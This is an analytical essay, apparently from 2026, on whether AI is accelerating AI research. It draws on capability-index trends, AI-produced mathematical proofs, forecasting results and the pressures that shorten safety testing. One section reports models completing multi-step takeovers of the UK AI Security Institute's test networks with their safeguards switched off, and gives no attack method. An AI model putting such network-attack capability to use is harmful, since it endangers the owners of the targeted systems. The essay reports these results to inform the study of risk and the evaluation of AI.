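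A jump at Claude Mythos Preview would also account for part of the measured speed-up. If the jump was worth about four months of past progress, subtracting it from the 1.9 years gained since October 2025 leaves nearly 1.6 years. That is close to dprkay's fit of a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. In a second version, dprkay allowed ten weeks for researchers to learn to use Mythos Preview before the slope changed, and got a slope 1.69 times the earlier one. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached about twice that rate. If so, the slope has risen more than once, which would be better evidence of a feedback loop than a single trend break.

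The newest score does not show a further rise in the rate of progress. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) compares two AECI scores for Anthropic's models from early December. An internal model scored 186.3, and Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest public model, scored 179.4. The gap of 6.9 points equals about three months of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year, and a reader of the post calculated that the internal model was on trend. One model cannot settle the matter, but this one fits steady exponential growth at the new, faster rate.

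The February 2026 trend break in OpenAI's data on how well its models predict held-out code could also be a sign of AI speeding up research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI was catching up after a delay. The company had failed to scale up the first stage of training for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model released around March 2026 as the result of two years of research arriving at once. Catching up would produce a large gain and then several quick ones, even if people had done all the work. gw thinks others need to rule out this explanation, but does not claim to have proved it.

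### How much faster researchers must have become

If AI did cause most of Anthropic's acceleration, it must have sped up individual researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better software and more training computation. If each normally supplies half of the progress, and computation keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because $(1+3)/2=2$. If software normally supplies two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

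Software research requires both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a smaller effect from AI and arrives at a range of 4 to 9 times as much labour.

The required speed-up also grows over time, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now makes researchers about ten times as productive, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff reported informally. AI's help would have to keep increasing just to sustain progress at the new rate. But Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment, argues that this help could grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Simple extrapolation would then predict superintelligence within a year.

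Another analysis gives AI less of the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but experiments are a separate use of a company's chips. Tadepalli uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

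$$(\text{labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}.$$

If the number of chips for experiments stays the same, tripling software progress takes about 7.4 times as much labour. If the company also triples the chips, it takes only three times as much. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for such an increase in chips lowers AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. The part of the acceleration that came from extra chips is not evidence for a software intelligence explosion, in which the number of chips stays fixed.

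OpenAI's figures show why chips for experiments matter. According to *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026), OpenAI researchers' use of AI rose about tenfold after July and code per person rose about eightfold, but experiments per researcher hardly grew. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and should have sped up research there as well. But a shortage of chips would also keep the number of experiments flat, and AI could still speed up research in that case by helping people choose better experiments.

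Naam's objection to extrapolating from benchmarks also applies here. OpenAI's internal estimate implies that the strongest models reach 80% success only on research tasks of about 12 minutes. If so, they seem unlikely to make a researcher ten times as productive.

One reply is that a researcher does not need an 80% success rate if checking the result is quick, since failed attempts waste little time. Another is that METR's estimate of faster progress comes from the scores of finished models and does not depend on how well AI performs internal tasks. Naam's evidence therefore casts more doubt on how much of the acceleration AI caused than on the acceleration itself. Much slower improvement on real work than on the benchmarks in AECI would also be evidence against the acceleration.

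### Whether AI can choose what to research

When chips for experiments are scarce, progress depends heavily on which experiments researchers choose to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this choice on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent carried out the work every time, so differences in programming skill could not affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task.

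The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. That pace implies that the best model in December was only about a quarter as efficient as the best experts. This is the strongest evidence that AI can ease the shortage of chips for experiments, since doubling efficiency helps as much as doubling the number of chips. The evidence comes from eight tasks on which a model can use the results of each experiment to choose the next.

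Models do much worse when they have to judge a proposal without trying it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

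With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from guessing. The lower scores in November do not prove that judgement had worsened, but they show no sign of the rapid improvement in *TasteVal*. The labels are also expert opinions, so a model that disagreed with them could occasionally be right.

In Tadepalli's model of the loop, the tasks that AI cannot do cap research output. Judging untested ideas may be one of those tasks. In capabilities research, a company with enough chips can avoid this task by running more experiments and keeping whatever raises the score. That is harder in safety research, where a good test score may not show whether a method will work on a much stronger model.

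## How widely the breakthroughs of 2026 reached

Part of the case for sudden progress is that each step in AI ability improves more fields of work than people expected. In 2026, AI systems settled famous problems in very different branches of mathematics, took over a test network that an earlier model had never managed to take over, and matched professional forecasters. But they remained unreliable at much of the ordinary research work inside the companies that built them. The largest gains came in fields where a computer can check an answer or later events show whether it was right.

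### One advance or many efforts

When AI improves in several fields in the same year, a single advance, such as a better way of training models to reason, may have carried over from one field to the next. Or a company may have worked on each field separately, with its own specialists and training data. If advances carry over, a company trying to improve its models' mathematics may also produce a dangerous ability that it never aimed for and does not test for. Otherwise, its plans are a fair guide to which dangers come next.

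Simultaneous gains in many fields are weak evidence that a single breakthrough caused them. A new model contains everything its developer has worked on since the last one, so ten separate projects can all show results on the same day. The good fit of the ECI, which describes each model's ability with a single number, is also weak evidence, because one number would fit well even if companies were improving every field in parallel.

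Scores in a field that the developer did not target are more informative. Suppose a company gives a model extra training in mathematics alone, and its mathematics score rises by 20 points. A 15-point rise in chemistry would mean that most of the gain carried over, while a one-point rise would mean that hardly any did. Only the developer can run this experiment on a leading model, so outsiders have to rely on unusual tests that companies are unlikely to have trained for. One such test, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had a short record.

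### From contest problems to open problems

Contest results were an early sign of the 2026 breakthroughs. In 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC, the top university programming contest, while the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI systems had earned perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

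A contest cannot measure further progress once a model has a perfect score. Contest problems also have known solutions that a gifted student can find in a few hours, while nobody has yet solved an open problem. AI models had begun to work on open problems well before contests stopped being able to measure their progress. In February 2026, OpenAI published its model's attempts at First Proof, a set of research-level problems. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a central conjecture about the unit distance problem, an 80-year-old question in geometry.

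Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and Anthropic, used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 19 July to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerned when a calculation built from polynomials can be reversed. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the conjecture dated from 1939 and that others had verified the result by the next morning.

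In September, an internal OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the proof after learning which method he and Alpöge were using on a related problem. OpenAI denied this, according to Scientific American.

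The autumn's results came from fields with little in common. On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding an answer even slightly better than the standard approximation is as hard as solving the hardest problems in the class NP. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new.

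Later that month, OpenAI proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), five outside experts accepted the proof but said OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it rests on.

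On 2 December, Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem with a five-page paper signed by Claude. The problem asks whether every well-behaved linear operation on a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself. Claude's counterexample shows the answer is no, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

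### The Riemann hypothesis

The year's best-known result concerns prime numbers, the whole numbers above one that are divisible only by one and themselves. Primes seem to appear at irregular intervals, but a formula gives a good estimate of how many lie below any given number. The Riemann hypothesis sets a tight limit on the error of that estimate. About 37.6 billion primes lie below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

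In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the zeros of the zeta function (the points where its value is zero) lie on a single line, except for some well-understood ones. In August 2026, an unreleased research version of Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the rest lie on that line. The previous bound was 41.6%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic had asked the model to attempt the hypothesis itself, and this result was a by-product.

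Hardly anyone thought this meant a full proof was near. Anthropic wrote that it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to one. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day.

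The proof is correct, but people do not yet fully understand it. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the proof is more than 250,000 pages long and that Alpöge had not yet written a formal paper. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) adds that the proof still lacked a complete explanation for human readers. This limits the breakthrough's reach for now, because mathematicians usually apply a proof's ideas to other problems, and they must understand those ideas first.

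### Three numbers that add up to zero

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −7, 1, 2, 5 and 9, for example, −7, 2 and 5 do. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps for a list of $n$ numbers, so doubling the list quadruples the work. A related problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of places in a network, and its textbook method takes about $n^3$ steps for $n$ places. After decades of very small improvements, computer scientists built a theory on the assumption that nobody could lower the exponents 2 and 3.

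Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. In practice, the gain is negligible. For a list of a million numbers, the work falls by a factor of

$$1{,}000{,}000^{\,0.0008}\approx1.011,$$

or about 1%, even if each step of the new method costs no more than a step of the old one. Halving the work would take a list of about $10^{376}$ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The result matters because it shows that the exponents can be lowered at all.

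Claude discovered the underlying algorithm. It multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers but computes only chosen entries of the answer. It uses a method from 1982, leaving out the operations that serve only the unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other known methods and failed. After Claude's discovery, they simplified, strengthened and extended the algorithm.

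This one algorithm sped up the solution of many problems at once, including the comparison of tree-shaped data such as RNA structures. Researchers had spent decades proving that a faster method for one problem would yield faster methods for others, and had mostly used these proofs to argue that all the problems were hard. When one problem turned out to be easier than expected, the same proofs provided faster methods for the rest. Most of the breakthrough's breadth therefore came from earlier work. The algorithm did not speed up two other central problems in the field, CNF-SAT and Orthogonal Vectors.

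### Whether the rise was visible beforehand

Someone who had followed the results from May to September could reasonably have expected more in the autumn, but it would have been much harder to predict which problems would be solved. The doubts about the Riemann hypothesis in August were about a particular mathematical technique, and may well have been right about it. They were a poor guide to when a proof would come because the models were improving so quickly.

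It is hard to say whether mathematics as a whole made a jump, because there is no common scale for comparing famous theorems. But two of the results improved a number with a long history. In 1974, Norman Levinson proved that at least a third of the relevant zeros of the zeta function lie on Riemann's line, and by 2020 the bound had reached five twelfths, a gain of 8.3 percentage points in 46 years. At that pace, Claude's gain of about 25.5 points would have taken roughly 140 years.

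The other number is the exponent of matrix multiplication, which determines how quickly the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI proved the exponent is at most 2.25, down from the previous bound of about 2.37. The record had fallen from 2.81 in 1969 to 2.371 in 2024, and at that average pace the new gain would have taken about 15 years. But nearly all of the earlier decline came before 1990, and at the pace since then the gain would have taken roughly a thousand years.

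These are jumps in mathematical knowledge, and AI ability may have risen more smoothly. While models are weaker than the best specialists, their progress doesn't show in the record of solved problems. Once they are stronger, they can solve many problems within a few months. Similarly, the record for crossing the Atlantic jumped once steadily improving aircraft had enough range. Computers can also check proofs easily, so a company can let a model try thousands of times and needs only one success.

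### General models or mathematical specialists

General-purpose models did much of this work. Claude Fable 5, which found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, is a public model that people also use for writing and programming. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that OpenAI credited GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship in September, with results in six areas, including high-dimensional geometry, coding theory and quantum complexity. Google's Cogentic is a team of agents running on the general model Gemini 4. Bauschard reports that Google posted six Cogentic papers in one day, on subjects from number theory to game theory, and that the company said people had supplied only the initial prompts.

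This is good evidence that one advance carried over within mathematics, since companies probably did not run separate programmes for fluid equations, prime numbers and infinite-dimensional spaces. More than one company had the ability. Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory five hours apart, according to Bauschard.

The evidence is weaker on whether the advance reached beyond mathematics. A general model may have been trained heavily on proofs, and several of the results came from unreleased models whose training outsiders cannot examine. Companies also announce their successes without saying how many other problems their models attempted. A set of problems chosen in advance, as in First Proof, gives a better idea of the failure rate.

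### Breaking into computer networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can take them over without human help. In April, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By December, OpenAI models had beaten a much harder network, Zero Energy.

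| Model | Test network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
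| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The figures for the two easier networks come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the hardest. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers left no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Zero Energy took five months to build and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to hold "for a lot longer". GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

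The test was easier than an attack on a well-defended company would be. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not describe the publicly available versions. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further limits. Automatic protection software was running, but no person or AI system was there to respond. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking in from outside. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services. However, AISI thinks a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results.

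A change from no successes to success in every run looks like a jump, but taking over a network is an all-or-nothing task. Moderate gains at each stage of the attack could have the same effect. The security company Irregular used finer measures. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on three of four levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
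|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

This is a large gain for one new model, but the model still failed most of the medium and hard challenges. The previous gain was small. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found GPT-5.6 Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. Progress was therefore uneven between releases, although two gains are too few to establish a trend against which to measure a jump. British officials have nevertheless described progress as sudden. AISI refers to the "jumps" from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the government case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* calls the same models a "step-change".

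According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks the ability to attack networks increasingly emerges as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. This is plausible, because finding a flaw in software draws on the same skills as writing and repairing it. GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics also fit the idea, although both gains could have come from separate training before the same release.

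Companies also train models specifically for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* introduces GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with extra training in finding unknown security flaws. OpenAI would have little reason to make this version if general training were enough. So general progress probably explains only part of the rise, and nobody outside the companies can say how much.

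### Forecasting and biology

Forecasting is a useful test of breadth because the questions range over politics, economics and science. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, which is a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025 but was about as small as the summer 2026 gap by spring 2026. Without figures from between those two springs, we cannot tell whether the bots caught up suddenly or steadily.

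In September, AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines and which no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). These results suggest that progress extends well beyond mathematics and code. But people designed these systems for forecasting, so some of the gain may come from that separate effort. Forecasting also resembles mathematics in that every question eventually gets a clear answer that developers can learn from.

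The evidence from biology is harder to interpret. In September, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. The system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

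CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. Two groups can make the same discovery independently, particularly when both are searching public databases. The case shows that AI agents can search a huge amount of biological data quickly, but until someone settles where the idea came from, it is weak evidence that the reasoning behind the mathematical proofs also produces discoveries in biology.

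### Uneven results from the same models

OpenAI's data on its own agents show large differences in success between similar kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on a training run but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. The success rates differ by a factor of about three, although both kinds of work involve computers and take place in the same company. If a single advance had lifted all of a model's abilities together, these rates should be fairly similar.

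The pattern depends partly on whether a computer can check the answer, because a program that scores attempts helps a model both in training and in use. Ordinary office work improved much more gradually in the MIT study, and models have done poorly at judging research proposals they could not try out. But easy checking cannot explain all of it, since people can test inference code too.

Knowing when to admit ignorance is another ability that has not improved with the rest. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it cannot answer a factual question correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. At that rate, if the model could answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, it would answer about 24 of the others wrongly and admit that it did not know the remaining 16.

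In October, the same company had found a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 but only 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. All four are advanced models, so the differences probably reflect how each developer trains its models to handle doubt. Developers can apparently reduce guessing a great deal, but they have to work on it separately.

### Task horizons inside OpenAI and Google

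Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work is the most direct challenge to the idea of broad progress. The 80% horizon he derived from benchmarks for the strongest models of September 2026 was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of 12 minutes and 177 times Google's, which must therefore be about 9 minutes. The forecasts in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, were more than a hundred times too high for both companies, even when Naam matched the forecasts to the companies' own models.

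OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on its own use of AI, says that the company now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim and a 12-minute horizon can both be accurate, because the intern works under human direction and need not succeed 80% of the time.

The ratio of 133 partly reflects a comparison between different models. It was only 33 for the models that OpenAI had used internally. If the internal horizon is 12 minutes in both cases, the benchmarks imply

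$$33\times12\text{ minutes}\approx6.6\text{ hours}$$

for those models. The remaining factor of four comes from setting OpenAI's models against the strongest ones from any company.

Using an 80% success threshold also widens the gap. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. That figure comes from the company's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which also supplied Naam's data. If three hours, the middle of that range, stands for the whole group, METR's curve passes through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at 180 minutes, which gives a 50% horizon of about 2.3 hours.

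On METR's benchmark, the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, so 6.6 hours at 80% corresponds to 26 to 40 hours at 50%. This roughly agrees with METR's November finding of about a work week. The gap between benchmark and workplace is then a factor of 12 to 17 instead of 33. The calculation is rough, since it draws a curve through only two points and assumes that both describe the same models and count success in the same way. It suggests that success in real research falls off slowly with task length, with agents failing at many short tasks but still completing a good share of long ones.

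Much of the remaining difference could come from how the two sources measure human time. METR timed people who knew the subject but usually not the particular project. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that contractors with this background took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person. If the classifier estimated the time for one of OpenAI's own researchers, a task it rated at 12 minutes could take an hour or more by METR's standard.

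Other differences work in the opposite direction. METR's models receive no help, but in OpenAI's September data, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. Those tasks are probably vaguer, and agents may do worse on them.

Naam is right that benchmark horizons do not transfer directly to a company's daily work, but his largest ratios exaggerate the gap. His claim that real-world horizons grow much more slowly than benchmarks predict is also open to question, because OpenAI reports that its researchers give agents longer and higher-level tasks as the models improve. If tasks of any given length also become harder, the measured horizon can stay nearly flat while the agents get much better. To measure the growth properly, OpenAI would have to run old and new models on the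 same sample of real tasks.

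## How quickly new abilities are put to use

The third premise is that people put a new ability to use soon after it appears. This holds for AI companies, whose staff often get a model first, but only partly for everyone else. A model can pass through four stages, which differ greatly in speed.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Date or rate |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff | Claude Mythos Preview in use by March 2026 |
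| Restricted release | Selected outsiders | Mythos Preview from 7 April 2026 |
| Public release | Anyone who signs up | A new leading model every two to three months |
| Diffusion | Firms, institutions and households | Weeks for a chatbot, years or decades for reorganised work |

### Use inside the companies

Anthropic's engineers handed most of their programming to AI in little more than a year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase rose from a few percent before February 2025, when the company launched its programming tool Claude Code, to more than 80% in May 2026. According to a Chinese news brief, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), the company stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over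 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

These figures show who wrote the code but don't measure its value. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity and almost certainly overstate the productivity gain. The multiple for the second quarter was only 8, and a nearly sixfold rise in one quarter suggests that the two figures may not measure the same thing. The earlier figure describes the typical engineer. If the later one is an average, a few engineers who run large teams of agents could have raised it.

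The filing's two figures are also hard to reconcile if Claude wrote exactly 90% of the code. With total output at 45 times the 2024 level, people would have written 4.5 times as much code by hand as in 2024, which is unlikely for engineers who now mostly direct and review. If they wrote no more than before, Claude's share must have been about 98%.

Writing code is also different from deciding what to build. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads. Anthropic's own models rate the work. They count AI as leading work, rather than collaborating with people on it, when AI makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). By this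 measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic plans to publish such figures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is nearly five doublings, or one every five and a half weeks. That pace cannot last, because two more doublings would take the share past 100%. The measure may also exaggerate how abrupt the change was, since a small improvement can move many tasks from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time. Doing 26% of the work also doesn't mean AI made 26% of the progress, since METR found in October that AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of model training.

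Heavy use can have a modest effect. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of only 1.6 times and calculates that this would make overall AI progress about 1.2 times as fast.

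Adoption is uneven even within an AI company. OpenAI reports that use of coding agents by its researchers is growing faster than use by its other teams. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

### Release intervals and testing time

Anthropic's main releases from early 2025 to the spring of 2026 seem at first to show a quickening pace.

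| Model | Release date | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 2.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 (selected users) | 2.0 |

Anthropic's releases did not clearly speed up from 2025 to 2026. The average gap in the table falls from three months to just over two, though the table leaves out Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller but very capable model released on 29 September 2025. With that model included, the average gap is just over two months in both years. OpenAI kept a similar pace in the second half of 2026, releasing GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

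The gain in ability per release grew. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores rise about 3 points in two months and a week at the old rate of 15.7 points a year, and more than 5 points at the recent rate of 29 points a year. Testers who get as much time as they did in 2025 therefore have to assess a change nearly twice as large.

A company can test one model while it trains the next, so the time between releases can differ from the time spent on testing. Outsiders have only patchy information about testing times. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to examine some recent models. GPT-4, released in 2023, had received six months of testing.

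More time for testing would help less if the tests no longer worked. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR notes that Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling of most of the company's tests of autonomy. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge that the model could not easily replace entry-level researchers. It later asked 18 researchers a similar question about Mythos Preview. According to Todd, one thought that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. With so few respondents, the conclusion could change if two or three of them changed their minds.

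Better tests take time to build. The AI Security Institute spent five months on Zero Energy, about twice the usual gap between leading models. In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

### Why companies hurry

A game with two companies shows how both can end up testing too little, even if neither wants to. Suppose each has a finished model and would earn $10 billion if both tested for six months. A company that releases at once while its rival is still testing takes $3 billion of the rival's sales. But every untested release carries a 10% chance of an accident that costs each company $20 billion in lost business, an expected cost of $2 billion each. The table gives one company's expected profit in billions of dollars.

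| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 10 | 5 |
| Company rushes | 11 | 6 |

Rushing earns $1 billion more whatever the rival does. So both rush, and each earns $6 billion instead of $10 billion. In general, a company in this game rushes if

$$g>pL,$$

where $g$ is the sales at stake, $p$ is the chance of an accident and $L$ is the part of the damage that the company itself bears. Harm to the public does not enter the calculation. If the law made a company pay a further $20 billion for an accident with its own model, the expected cost of rushing would rise to $4 billion. Testing would then be the better choice whatever the rival did.

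A new model can bring in a lot of revenue. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a Financial Times report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35% in less than two months, to over $40 billion, after the launch of GPT-5.6 in July. Anthropic's had reached $65 billion, up from $47 billion in May. Companies also face pressure from investors and from creditors, who must be paid whether or not the newest model is on sale. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) lists Anthropic's enormous off-balance-sheet commitments for infrastructure among the risks to its stability.

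Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, shorten the period in which a developer can charge a high price for a leading model. If that period lasts six months, a two-month delay for testing could cost the developer a third of the extra income from the higher price. The loss is smaller if the makers of cheaper competing models have to train them on the leading model's answers, because they cannot start until it is on sale.

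To escape such a game, companies need an agreement that each side can check. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to slow down together. Anthropic has since argued that computing power is among the easiest inputs to verify, according to Wheatley, and The Decoder reports that the company wants the world to have the option of a verifiable pause. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits that each company could adopt individually. In the game above, a company that kept to such a limit while its rival ignored it would earn only $5 billion, the worst result in the table. Companies that make individual promises therefore need some assurance that others will follow.

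### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Contrary to the game's prediction, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model a few months ahead of the company's earlier trend, only to selected users. They included participants in Project Glasswing, an effort to find and repair flaws in important software. According to Anthropic, the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks. Fixing flaws, rather than finding them, then became the slow part of the work, so even defenders with early access needed time to put the new ability to use.

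The case shows that a company can hold back a leading model, but the commercial pressure to release this one was weaker than usual. Selected customers could still pay for Mythos Preview, and nine days later Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, giving it a new model to sell to everyone else. Todd notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model, and that a shortage of computing power was already limiting the company's growth. Anthropic might therefore have struggled to serve the whole public even if it had wanted to, and outsiders cannot tell how much of its restraint came from caution.

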